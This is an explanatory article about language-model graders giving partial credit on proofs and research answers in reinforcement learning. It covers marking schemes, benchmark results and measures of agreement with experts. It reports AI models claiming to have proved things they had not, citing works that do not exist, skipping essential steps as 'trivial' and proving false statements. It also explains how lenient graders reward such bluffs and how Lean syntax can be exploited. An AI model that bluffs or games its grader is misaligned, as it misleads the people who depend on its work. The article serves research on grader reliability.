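# Partial credit from language-model graders on proofs and open-ended research questions

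## Why proofs and research answers need a grader

Partial credit is a score above zero and below full marks for an incomplete or flawed answer. Examiners have long given it to students, and companies that build large language models have recently begun to use it in training. A model called the *policy* writes a mathematical proof or an answer to a research question, and a language model called the *grader* scores it. Training then makes the policy more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

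Developers use an ordinary computer program to check answers where they can, and much of the recent progress in machine mathematics came from problems that can be checked this way. Most proofs and research answers cannot, so developers turn to the second-best option of having one language model grade another.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning changes a model by rewarding what it does instead of showing it what to do. In mathematics, the standard version uses problems with a single correct value, such as the number of ways to tile a 3-by-20 strip with dominoes, and a file of those values. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its result in a marked box at the end. A short program compares the box with the file and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The training method then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text that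 earned a 1 more probable, and the cycle repeats on other problems. No human reads the reasoning, the check takes almost no compute, and eloquent writing doesn't affect the reward.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on a model for writing proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit this recipe with taking language models from poor results to near-saturation within a year on contests such as the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number. But they point out that the reward depends only on the boxed answer, so when a model reaches the right number through faulty logic or a lucky mistake, training reinforces the faulty reasoning too. They add that a problem beginning "Prove that" often has no value to box, because the question already states the conclusion and only the derivation can earn credit.

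Some models reach correct final answers through faulty reasoning much more often than others. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected over 5,000 proofs by language models and had human experts, mostly former olympiad contestants, judge each one correct or incorrect. For one group of problems with known final answers, they checked whether the solutions that reached the right answer also had valid arguments. When a valid argument was required too, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. A reward based only on the final answer does not reflect this difference.

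Research questions are also hard to grade by checking a final answer, because good answers can differ widely. Some do end in a single value. MathArena, a platform run from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on new mathematics, builds such questions from the abstracts of recent papers, and its paper *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 74% of them correctly. But if the question is how to find out whether hydrogen is making a new alloy crack, a good answer is a plan. Two good plans may share hardly a sentence, and one may include a control experiment that the other lacks while the other rules out a rival explanation. Developers therefore write a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for that one question, and a grader judges each criterion separately. On an open problem, nobody has a solution yet, so there is nothing to compare an answer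 with.

### Strong answers, weak proofs

The gap between models' answers and their proofs became hard to ignore in 2025. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have seen them in training. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts graded the solutions, with two experts assigned to each problem. Each problem was worth 7 points, for a total of 42.

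The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 12.6 out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini followed with 10.3, 9.1 and 8.0, and most of the points came from the two easiest problems. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. At the time, models of this generation were matching top human competitors in contests that require only a numerical answer.

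Almost every attempt claimed success, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not solved a problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 conceded that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Some failures also looked like effects of training on boxed values. Problem 5 asks for all positive integers k with a certain property, and the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualifies but then boxed only the number 2. In other attempts, models checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern they found held in general, which is a decent way to guess a value but does not prove it. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing to reward schemes built on boxed answers. Such schemes plausibly also encourage guessing from patterns, since they reward any correct guess, but the study did not test this.

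### Proof-writing in 2026

Those low scores lasted about a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 earned 98.2% of the points on the 2026 USAMO and its predecessor GPT-5.4 earned 95.2%. Language-model graders proposed the marks, and the MathArena team then reviewed every solution by hand. Other models' scores varied widely, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4%, DeepSeek-v4-Pro at 60.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.0%, though the team warns that six problems are too few to rank models reliably. For comparison, the paper gives just below 5% for the best model released before USAMO 2025, which fits the 2.0 points of Grok 3 and the original DeepSeek-R1. The rise is still steep if the baseline is instead the 10.3 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Petrov and colleagues count among the models available before the problems came out.

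In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. In July 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), had scored all 42. Huawei claimed the same for its system Celia, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

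It is less clear than the headlines suggest who confirmed these scores, because in the July coverage the evidence for official marking is the companies' own account. RedNote stated that the problems reached the companies only after the students had finished, that the rules forbade human intervention, and that its solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) describes an evaluation separate from the students' contest, and adds that the companies had not published enough detail to compare computing resources or numbers of attempts. The IMO's news page (2026) ran headlines on 20 and 24 July about the closing ceremony and about former contestants who had won Fields Medals, but none about AI scores.

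Official marking would cover the script, not how it was produced. The Express Tribune reported that IMO judges certified the results of some developers, including Google, in 2025. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that year that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power used and any human involvement.

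Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, obtained four more perfect scores in 2026 by running the problems through systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude marked the proofs. So four of the six perfect scores are only as reliable as a language-model grader, which in Anthropic's case was marking proofs from its own maker's system.

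In the first half of 2026, models did worse outside contests. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026, in *Nature*) reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen mathematical problems. Results on MathArena's BrokenArXiv test are more troubling for anyone who wants to train on proofs. Each question alters a statement from a new paper so that it is false, then asks a model to prove it. A model passes if it spots the falsehood or admits that it has no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 38%, while many others passed less than 20% of the time and usually offered a proof of the false statement.

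### How people mark an incomplete proof

Human markers have dealt with unfinished arguments for decades, and researchers have borrowed their scale. Each IMO problem carries 0 to 7 points in whole numbers. No general rule fixes what each number means, but custom runs roughly as follows:

- 7 is a complete proof, give or take blemishes that nobody would dispute.
- 5 goes to an argument that is right in its main lines but has a real gap or a missing case, of a kind the contestant could evidently have repaired.
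- 3 means substantial progress, for instance a key lemma with a proof, while a large part of the solution is still absent.
- 1 rewards a single useful step beyond the obvious. Pages of true remarks that lead nowhere get 0.

The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the UK team's marks, which give some idea of how markers use the scale. Of 36 marks, 21 were sevens, seven were ones and six were zeros. The other two were a 3 and a 6. This is a small sample from one strong team, but it is consistent with markers rarely giving intermediate marks. Those marks still matter, since three of the six students finished on 22 points, one short of a silver medal.

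A *marking scheme*, the list of points available for a problem, shows why two incomplete proofs can deserve different marks. Problem 1 of USAMO 2025 asks for a proof that, for any fixed positive integers k and d, every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d when n is odd and large enough. Petrov and colleagues gave 1 point for a formula giving each digit and 3 for rearranging it into a form that can be bounded. They gave 2 more for proving that the digit in position i, counting from zero at the right, is at least n/2^i, rounded down. The last point was for finishing the proof by choosing how large n must be and showing that n^k has at most k digits. The proof needs this limit because the bound gets weaker as i grows, so without it no choice of n would work for every digit.

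Under this scheme, a student who writes down the digit formula, tries n = 5, 7 and 9, and declares that the pattern continues would earn 1. A student who does everything except count the digits would earn 6. Both proofs are incomplete, and both may end with the same confident sentence. But the second proof needs only one more line (n^k is smaller than (2n)^k, so it has at most k digits), while the first lacks the idea that the whole solution depends on.

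Marking schemes never cover every case, so the IMO's markers, called coordinators, also discuss scripts with each other. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a forum post written after the 2025 contest, one of them explained that they decide marks using confidential schemes, input from the national team leaders and discussion with other coordinators, so that marking is consistent. The coordinator contrasted this with the closing party, where AI company representatives walked around with laptops and asked coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot.

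### Lean: accept or reject

One way to avoid all this judgment is to use Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step against fixed logical rules. The program either accepts or rejects a proof, so one that lacks only the remark about the number of digits fails just as a nearly empty one does. As a training signal, Lean shares the main advantage of the boxed answer, which is that style doesn't affect the result, and it also checks the reasoning.

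Most mathematics, however, exists only in ordinary prose with symbols, which leaves routine steps to the reader. Before a theorem can be translated into Lean, the definitions and earlier theorems it depends on must be written in Lean too, and for recent research much of this has not been done. *Beyond Benchmarks* says that a single research-level problem can take thousands of lines. The best score on MathArena's set of 41 such problems was 17%, in one attempt on a moderate budget, and the team expects it to rise. A year earlier, Dekoninck and colleagues had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved four times as many problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, as the best model that wrote formal proofs.

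A theorem's Lean translation may also differ subtly from what its author meant, so a human expert checks each of MathArena's translated statements, and the team also runs a tool to stop models from exploiting Lean's syntax to change a statement's meaning. A plan to test an alloy has no useful Lean translation.

### The loop, and what it pays for

For proofs in prose and for research answers, developers replace the answer-checking program with a grader. Shao and colleagues trained their proof model this way, using a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same problem, and the grader scores each one. GRPO then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely in future and those that scored below it less likely. Over many rounds, the policy drifts towards whatever scores well.

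Partial credit is useful on hard problems. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the digit problem and none is complete. If only a complete proof earns points, all eight score 0, so no attempt scores above the average and the method has nothing to reinforce. If the grader can give 1 point for the digit formula and 4 points to an attempt that also finds the rearrangement, training makes the better attempt more likely, and the policy may eventually produce complete proofs that it would almost never have produced by luck.

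GRPO uses only the scores, so a mistaken mark affects training as much as a correct one. Petrov and colleagues saw o3-mini label essential steps "trivial" and skip them, and on problem 6 all four attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the researchers could not find. If a grader gives 4 points to an attempt like that and 1 point to the honest failures in the same group, training makes the bluff more likely, and nothing later in the loop corrects the error. The question for any such grader is whether it gives a 3 or a 4 out of 7 for a real step towards the solution or for an unfinished argument that reads well.

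## Writing a marking scheme that gives partial credit

Before reading any answers, the writer of a marking scheme decides which parts of an unfinished proof are worth points. If the scheme is too loose, even a grader that applies it accurately will give marks to answers that don't deserve them.

### The parts of a scheme

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, describe a small open model that they trained to write olympiad proofs, using marking schemes to set the reward. They print one of the schemes, in shortened form, for a problem about a sequence of numbers. It has three parts:

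- Checkpoints, which add up to 7 points. Stating or proving a certain inequality earns 1, showing that the sequence is bounded earns 4, and showing that it is periodic earns 2.
- Zero-credit items, which are remarks that sound relevant but earn nothing. Here the example is an unsupported claim that d(n), a quantity in the problem, is less than n.
- Deductions, which include caps. An answer that proves the sequence bounded but falls short of a full solution can get at most 5 of 7.

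The first two checkpoints already add up to 5 points, and the cap at 5 stops a grader from adding a sixth for a confident but unproved remark about periodicity. The first checkpoint is weaker, because it gives a point for *stating* the inequality, which a model can do without any idea of how to prove it.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete marking scheme for problem 2 of USAMO 2025. In the problem, a polynomial of degree n has no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every degree-k factor with real coefficients has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The contestant must prove that the polynomial has a root that is not real. The paper's dataset, ProofBench, pairs 435 model-written proofs of 145 contest problems with experts' marks.

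The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and reduces the problem to n = k + 1 (1 point). Dropping one root at a time then gives n factors. Each has a zero in one of the n − 2 positions between its first and last coefficients, so two factors must share a position (2 points). Removing both corresponding roots from the polynomial therefore leaves two adjacent zero coefficients (2 points). A lemma rules this out when the roots are real and distinct (2 points, or 1 for a partial proof).

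An answer that stops at the shared position can get at most 3. An answer with a flawed proof of the lemma can get at most 5, even if three perfect checkpoints and partial credit for the lemma would otherwise add up to 6. Merely naming theorems or working through particular polynomials earns nothing.

Ma and colleagues had a language model write these schemes and told it to give at least 4 points to the main idea and at most 3 to routine work. Only the largest single deduction applies, so an answer doesn't lose points twice for the same mistake. If a problem has several known routes, each gets its own chain of checkpoints, and the grader uses the score from the best chain instead of adding them up. Otherwise, an answer that sketched the opening of three different approaches could collect the early points from each.

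### Three answers under two schemes

Suppose the problem is to prove that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 whenever p is a prime greater than 3.

The reference solution factors p² − 1 as (p − 1)(p + 1). Since p is odd, these are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and the product is a multiple of 8. One of the three consecutive integers p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it can't be p, so the product is also a multiple of 3. Because 3 and 8 have no common factor, the product is a multiple of 24.

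A careful scheme might read as follows:

- 3 points for proving that 8 divides p² − 1 (only 1 if the answer gets no further than 4).
- 3 points for proving that 3 divides p² − 1.
- 1 point for combining the two, available only if the answer has proved both.
- A complete and correct proof by any other route gets 7.
- Nothing for checking particular primes, for the factorisation alone, or for remarking that 24 = 3 × 8.
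- At most 5 if the answer splits the primes into two cases and handles only one.

Answer A uses a different method. Dividing p by 6 leaves remainder 1 or 5, since any other remainder would make p a multiple of 2 or 3. So p is 6k + 1 or 6k − 1 for some whole number k, and p² − 1 is 12k(3k + 1) or 12k(3k − 1). Either k is even, or k is odd and both 3k + 1 and 3k − 1 are even, so the number multiplying 12 is even and 24 divides p² − 1. The proof is complete and gets 7.

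Answer B starts from p = 2m + 1, which gives p² − 1 = 4m(m + 1). Either m or m + 1 is even, so 8 divides p² − 1. The writer adds that divisibility by 3 would finish the proof, since 24 = 3 × 8, but admits not knowing how to show this. The answer gets a score of 3.

Answer C reads best of the three. It factors p² − 1 as (p − 1)(p + 1), notes that 24 = 3 × 8 and that 3 and 8 have no common factor, and reduces the task to proving divisibility by each. It then asserts that both "follow from the standard properties of consecutive integers", without stating which properties or where it matters that p is a prime greater than 3. It gets 0 under the careful scheme. A generous marker might give it a point, because the missing facts are true and easy, and a reader who knows them is tempted to fill them in.

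A careless scheme might give 2 points for factoring p² − 1 as (p − 1)(p + 1), 2 for bringing in consecutive integers, 2 for splitting 24 into 3 and 8, and 1 for stating the conclusion. It looks sensible on a quick read because each item matches a line of the reference solution.

| Answer | Careful scheme | Careless scheme | Careless scheme, with 7 for any complete proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete proof by another route | 7 | 1 | 7 |
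| B: proves divisibility by 8 only | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C: fluent, proves nothing | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The careless scheme reverses the order. Adding a rule that any complete proof gets 7 raises A's score to 7, but C still ties with A and beats B by 3 points. If a GRPO group contains only B and C, B scores above the group average of 1.5 under the careful scheme, while C scores above the group average of 5.5 under the careless one.

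### How many grades to use

Some laboratories grade on fewer values than eight, and the three answers show what that loses.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built IMO-ProofBench, a 60-problem benchmark described in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Their guideline has four grades: correct (7), almost correct with minor errors (6), mostly incorrect with some relevant results (1) and incorrect (0). Under it, answer A would still get 7 and answer C would still get 0, but answer B would most naturally drop from 3 to 1, the same grade as an answer with one useful remark. Luong and colleagues let their experts depart from the guideline and give any whole number from 0 to 7. But for a companion set of 1,000 marked proofs, they converted the marks to the four grades to reduce the noise of fine scoring.

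DeepSeekMath-V2 scores proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A proof gets 0.5 if its logic is sound overall but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a critical gap. The scale therefore gives partial credit for nearly finished proofs but not for early progress. B has a critical gap, so it scores the same as C, and GRPO would not favor either one.

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had experts mark proofs of 272 university-level problems on six levels: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. The levels are closer together near the top, where 0.9 means a slip in exposition and counts as a pass. A mark of 0.25 means a fundamental logical failure. Giving credit for such a failure is harmless in a benchmark, but if a developer used the same scale as a reward, C could plausibly receive a quarter of the marks.

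Coarse scales make it easier for markers to agree. Suppose two markers differ by a single point. On the 0 to 7 scale they always disagree. If they use the four bands 0, 1–3, 4–6 and 7 instead, they disagree only when their marks are 0 and 1, 3 and 4, or 6 and 7, which is three of the seven possible pairs. ProofBench's experts in effect used both scales. When two of them differed by more than a point, they had to agree on the proof's band. Within the middle bands, they accepted small initial differences and settled them by discussion.

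Disagreements that survive on a coarse scale can cost more, though. On the IMO-ProofBench guideline, the step from "partial" to "almost" is 5 points.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) also chose four grades for their own expert marking in *RefGrader*, because they expected the 0 to 7 scale to produce more inconsistent marks and take considerably more work. Their lowest grade covers marks of 0 and 1 and becomes a 1 when they convert it back to the 7-point scale, so a grader that correctly gives 0 to a worthless proof counts as one point off.

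### Who writes the scheme

Experts write the marking schemes for contests. The only public ones Ma and colleagues found that they could use as examples were those that Evan Chen, an olympiad coach, had published for the United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad. They took their three-part layout from his guidance to markers.

Training takes thousands of problems, which makes expert-written schemes expensive, so developers use language models to write them. For ProofBench, two experts rated model-written schemes from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (as good as an expert's). They preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's schemes to o3's on 18 problems. On another 36, they slightly preferred the schemes Gemini wrote without worked examples in its instructions to those it wrote with them. Both experts gave 2 or 3 to 35 of those 36 schemes, and they judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset reasonable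 and of high quality.

Gonzalez and colleagues relied more on people. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted their rubrics, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts then revised the rubrics until they matched how the experts themselves would mark. At the other extreme, Qu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the schemes for their roughly 5,000 training problems. They first used an automated filter to discard problems whose reference proofs had large logical gaps. The filter matters because they followed the framework of Ma and colleagues, whose instructions tell the scheme-writing model to treat the official solution as fully correct, so a gap in the solution would carry over into the scheme.

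The ratings for ProofBench look reassuring, but the experts commented that many schemes gave partial credit merely for stating a lemma, definition or formula, with no proof and no sign of why it mattered. They called this the most significant problem to fix. The careless scheme above has the same fault. A scheme with this fault could still get a 2, which meant "mostly correct" with details to improve. Ma and colleagues revised their instructions in response to such feedback, and the final version gives no credit for a conjecture without proof.

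The experts also complained that the model tied its points to the steps of the official solution. On one problem, Chen's scheme instead gave points for how strong a bound the contestant had proved, by whatever method. Someone who proved a weaker bound without following the official solution would do well under Chen's scheme and badly under the model's.

Ma and colleagues then tested how much the choice of scheme affects the grader. They gave o3 the reference solutions and had it mark the ProofBench proofs three times: with the original schemes, with new ones that Gemini wrote from the same instructions, and with new ones that o3 wrote itself. o3's marks were closest to the experts' with the original schemes, differing by 0.96 points on average, compared with 1.16 with Gemini's new schemes and 1.20 with o3's own. The share of marks within one point of the experts' fell from 76.5% with the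 original schemes to about 70% with either replacement.

The table of results labels the original schemes "human", but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those too, so the results don't show that human-written schemes work better. The experts had the original schemes to hand when they marked the proofs, which gave a grader using the same schemes an advantage in matching their marks. To learn which schemes are better, experts would have to mark the proofs afresh with each set.

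The new Gemini schemes also ranked the answers to each problem about as well as the originals did. Their ranking agreement was 0.515, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.502 for the originals and 0.460 for o3's schemes. Rewriting a scheme with the same model mainly raised the marks, by 0.2 points on average, without changing their order much. This does less harm to GRPO than reordering the answers would, because GRPO compares answers to the same problem.

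### Deriving a scheme from many solutions

Mahdavi and colleagues built RefGrader, which starts from many solutions so that grading doesn't depend on one official route. They first measured how well Gemini 2.5 Pro grades when given only the problem, the attempted proof and a general description of the 0 to 7 scale.

Mahdavi and colleagues used two sets of proofs with human marks. One had 90 problems from the IMO Shortlist, the candidate problems for the contest, each with a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other had solutions by twelve models to the 2025 IMO and USAMO, which MathArena had published with marks. So many of these solutions had scored 0 that the team kept only about one in seven of the zeros.

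On the MathArena set, the unaided grader was off by 2.32 points on average, while giving every proof the average mark would have been off by only 1.87. The grader could tell a complete proof from an incomplete one, and its marks for proofs worth 5 or more were mostly sound. But it typically gave a few points too many to proofs that the human markers had given 0 to 3, and it almost never gave less than 3. With low marks inflated like this, answer C might well earn as much as B.

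Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that judging progress is harder than judging completeness. To give a fair mark to half a proof, a grader must know how far that approach is from working, and being able to solve the problem some other way doesn't tell it. So they gave the grader solutions to compare with, which they collected from the Art of Problem Solving forum. The full procedure has five steps:

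1. A model sorts the forum solutions into groups that share the same main ideas in the same order, and picks a clean representative of each.
2. Given a new attempt, it finds the group whose sequence of ideas is closest.
3. It breaks that group's solution into two to five main insights, each with the smaller steps needed to carry it out.
4. It divides 7 points among the insights in whole numbers, with rules for taking off points, in halves if necessary, when smaller steps are missing.
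5. It looks for errors in the attempt, both directly and by finding contradictions with the reference solution, and then marks it under the scheme.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 do not depend on the attempt, so a laboratory can run them once per problem and store the results.

The average error on the MathArena set fell from 2.32 to 1.49. Giving more points to insights that a contestant would find harder to think of lowered it further, to 1.33. Giving points for reaching milestones, meaning intermediate statements that the attempt proves in the same or an equivalent form, lowered it to 1.26. Combining the two refinements gave an error of 1.50, worse than either alone. On the Shortlist problems, the unaided grader's error was 1.76 and the best versions reached about 1.2.

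Showing the grader a matching solution with no scheme barely helped on the MathArena set (2.27), which suggests that most of the improvement came from the scheme. But the full procedure also used a much longer grading prompt, with instructions to trace how each error affects later steps, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt. Extra computation is a less likely explanation, since averaging several runs of the unaided grader brought no consistent improvement.

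The milestone version comes closest to Chen's practice of marking what a contestant has proved rather than the route taken. But under the basic procedure's grading prompt, an attempt that replaces one of the main insights with a different one and doesn't carry it through gets nothing for that part, even if the idea is right. Grouping many solutions makes this less likely, because a known route probably has its own group. A half-finished proof by a route that nobody on the forum had tried would still risk getting 0, the same score as a bluff.

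## Measuring agreement with expert graders

Even with a good marking scheme, the grader has to decide whether an attempt has earned each point. To measure how well a model does this, researchers have experts and the model mark the same proofs, then compare the marks. They usually summarize the comparison in one or two numbers, and some of the most popular measures look excellent even for a grader that gives every unfinished proof too many marks.

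### Six measures on six proofs

Suppose experts give six proofs the marks 0, 1, 1, 2, 7 and 7, and a grader gives them 2, 3, 3, 4, 7 and 7. The grader gives both complete proofs the correct mark and puts the incomplete ones in the right order, but gives each incomplete proof two points too many. In the formulas below, e is the experts' mark for a proof, g is the grader's mark, n is the number of proofs, and Σ is the sum over all the proofs.

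The *mean absolute error* is the average distance between the two marks, Σ|g − e| / n. It doesn't show whether a grader marks too high or too low. A grader that marked the four incomplete proofs perfectly but gave each complete proof a 3 would have the same error as this one, 1.33 points, even though its mistake would be marking complete proofs too harshly.

The *signed bias*, Σ(g − e) / n, shows the direction of the grader's errors, and a positive value means leniency. Here it is +1.33. Each incomplete proof gained two points, but the complete proofs were already at the top of the scale and gained nothing, which lowers the average. Twenty more complete proofs, all marked correctly, would reduce the bias to about +0.3. Errors in opposite directions also cancel, so a grader that gave all six proofs a 3 would have a bias of exactly 0.

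The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely one list of marks follows the other along a straight line:

r = Σ(g − ḡ)(e − ē) / √( Σ(g − ḡ)² × Σ(e − ē)² )

Here ḡ and ē are the average marks. Adding two points to every mark, or halving every mark, leaves r unchanged. In the example, r is 34 / √(23.3 × 50), or about 0.995.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* compares the disagreement with what chance would produce:

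κ = 1 − D / D_random

D is the average of (g − e)² over the proofs. D_random is the same average over every possible pairing of one grader mark with one expert mark, as if the grader had assigned its marks in random order. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Unlike the correlation, it falls when a grader shifts all its marks upwards, but it also depends heavily on the spread of marks in the test set. In the example, D is 2.67 and D_random is 14, so kappa is 0.81. Without the two complete proofs, kappa drops to 0.20, although the grader's marks on the other four are unchanged.

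The *share within one point* is the fraction of proofs for which |g − e| is at most 1. It reveals this grader's errors, but it would be 100% for a grader that gave every incomplete proof one extra point.

The *false-positive rate at a pass mark* is how often the grader scores a proof at or above the mark when experts score it below. It misses any leniency that doesn't lift a proof from failing to passing, so it depends heavily on where the mark is set.

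| Measure | All six proofs | The four incomplete proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.33 | 2 |
| Signed bias | +1.33 | +2 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.995 | 1 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Share within one point | 33% | 0% |
| False-positive rate, pass mark 7 | 0% | 0% |
| False-positive rate, pass mark 3 | 75% | 75% |

Most of the favorable figures in the middle column depend on the two complete proofs. Researchers should therefore report bias separately for weak proofs (say, expert marks of 0 to 3), middling ones (4 to 6) and complete ones. This grader's bias would be +2 on weak proofs and 0 on complete ones, and the set has no middling proofs. Separate figures matter in training because a policy working on problems near the limit of its ability writes mostly weak proofs.

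An even bonus like this wouldn't change which of two incomplete attempts GRPO rewards more, but it would shrink the extra reward for finishing, since a complete proof would beat the best incomplete one by 3 points instead of 5. Real graders are unlikely to add the same bonus to every incomplete attempt. A correlation over a whole test set won't show whether they do, because it mixes the ranking of attempts at the same problem, which is what GRPO uses, with the easier task of separating problems the models mostly solved from those they mostly failed.

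### How closely two experts agree

Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement we can expect from a model. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured this disagreement on Trojan-Bench(H), a set of 48 solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems. They started from correct solutions, picked a target mark at random and inserted errors that would lower the score to that mark under MathArena's marking schemes. More than half of the inserted errors were logical gaps or misapplied theorems. An error in a basic step lost more points, because later steps depend on it.

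Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions. Their marks were within one point for 85% and within two points for 94%, with a mean absolute difference of 0.62 points. Neither expert was noticeably more generous. The correlation between their marks was 0.89, and kappa was 0.76.

The experts' kappa of 0.76 seems too low given the other figures. Kappa can be calculated from the spread of the marks and the root-mean-square difference between the markers (the square root of D), which was 1.09 points here. The results that Ospanov and colleagues publish for the models imply that the experts' marks have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Together, these should give a kappa of about 0.85 to 0.9. The 0.76 may be an average of separate kappas for the six problems, which would lower it just as removing the complete proofs did above. If so, experts agree better than 0.76 suggests, and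 the models fall further short of expert agreement.

Judging a proof as right or wrong should be easier than giving it a mark. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges label about a tenth of the proofs, and the judges agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. A judge who misses an error may accept a flawed proof, so even the human labels are probably slightly lenient.

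### Twenty models on Trojan-Bench

Ospanov and colleagues then had 20 models mark the same 48 solutions, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. The models range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026. All 20 were given the reference solution and the marking scheme, and 14 also marked the solutions without either. The table shows some of the results, with each mark averaged over 16 attempts and rounded.

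| Grader | Kappa, with solution and scheme | Bias | Kappa, with neither | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning) | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.52 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reasoning) | 0.55 | +1.17 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
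| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

None of the models reached the experts' 0.76, or the 0.70 that some guidance on automated scoring in education treats as acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts on the share of grades within one point, with 73% compared with their 85%.

With the reference solution and scheme, 18 of the 20 models gave marks that were too high on average in single attempts, 15 of them by more than a point. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning was the only clearly severe grader. Averaging 16 attempts improved some kappas but barely changed the bias, because it only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-4o's marks were 3.06 points too high with one attempt or 16.

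Without the solution and scheme, 11 of the 14 models graded too harshly on average, though two or three only slightly. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a scheme acts as an anchor, and that smaller graders in particular tend to award most of the points on each line. This mistake is easy to make on Trojan-Bench, because each solution is a correct proof that has been partly damaged, so nearly every line of the scheme has a matching passage. Without a scheme, a grader that finds the damage has no list of intact parts to credit and may mark down the whole proof. That could also explain why GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2.5 agreed better with the experts without the solution and scheme.

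The RefGrader study found, by contrast, that its unaided grader was a few points too generous to weak proofs. The two results are compatible because the average expert mark on Trojan-Bench is about 4, which leaves plenty of room to mark too low, whereas a proof worth 0 can only be marked too high. A grader whose marks tend towards the middle of the scale would look harsh on one set and lenient on the other, and its overall bias wouldn't show this.

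Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in the same way, which gave them a second set of 200 solutions. The results on this set resemble the worked example. GPT-4o's marks correlate with the target marks at 0.53, so it might seem a rough but usable grader, but its kappa is 0.12 and its bias is +3.37. Kimi K2.5 has a correlation of 0.70 and a bias of +2.23.

The main set is small, and its six problems and their solutions had been public for months before most of these models came out. The weak attempts of a policy in training are seldom official solutions with a gap in them, so the results measure how well a model finds a hidden flaw more than how well it judges how far a failed approach got. A model's bias also depends on the grading procedure. Ospanov and colleagues' method, MABGrader, cut Gemini 3 Pro's bias from +1.38 to +0.34.

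### Averages over many proofs

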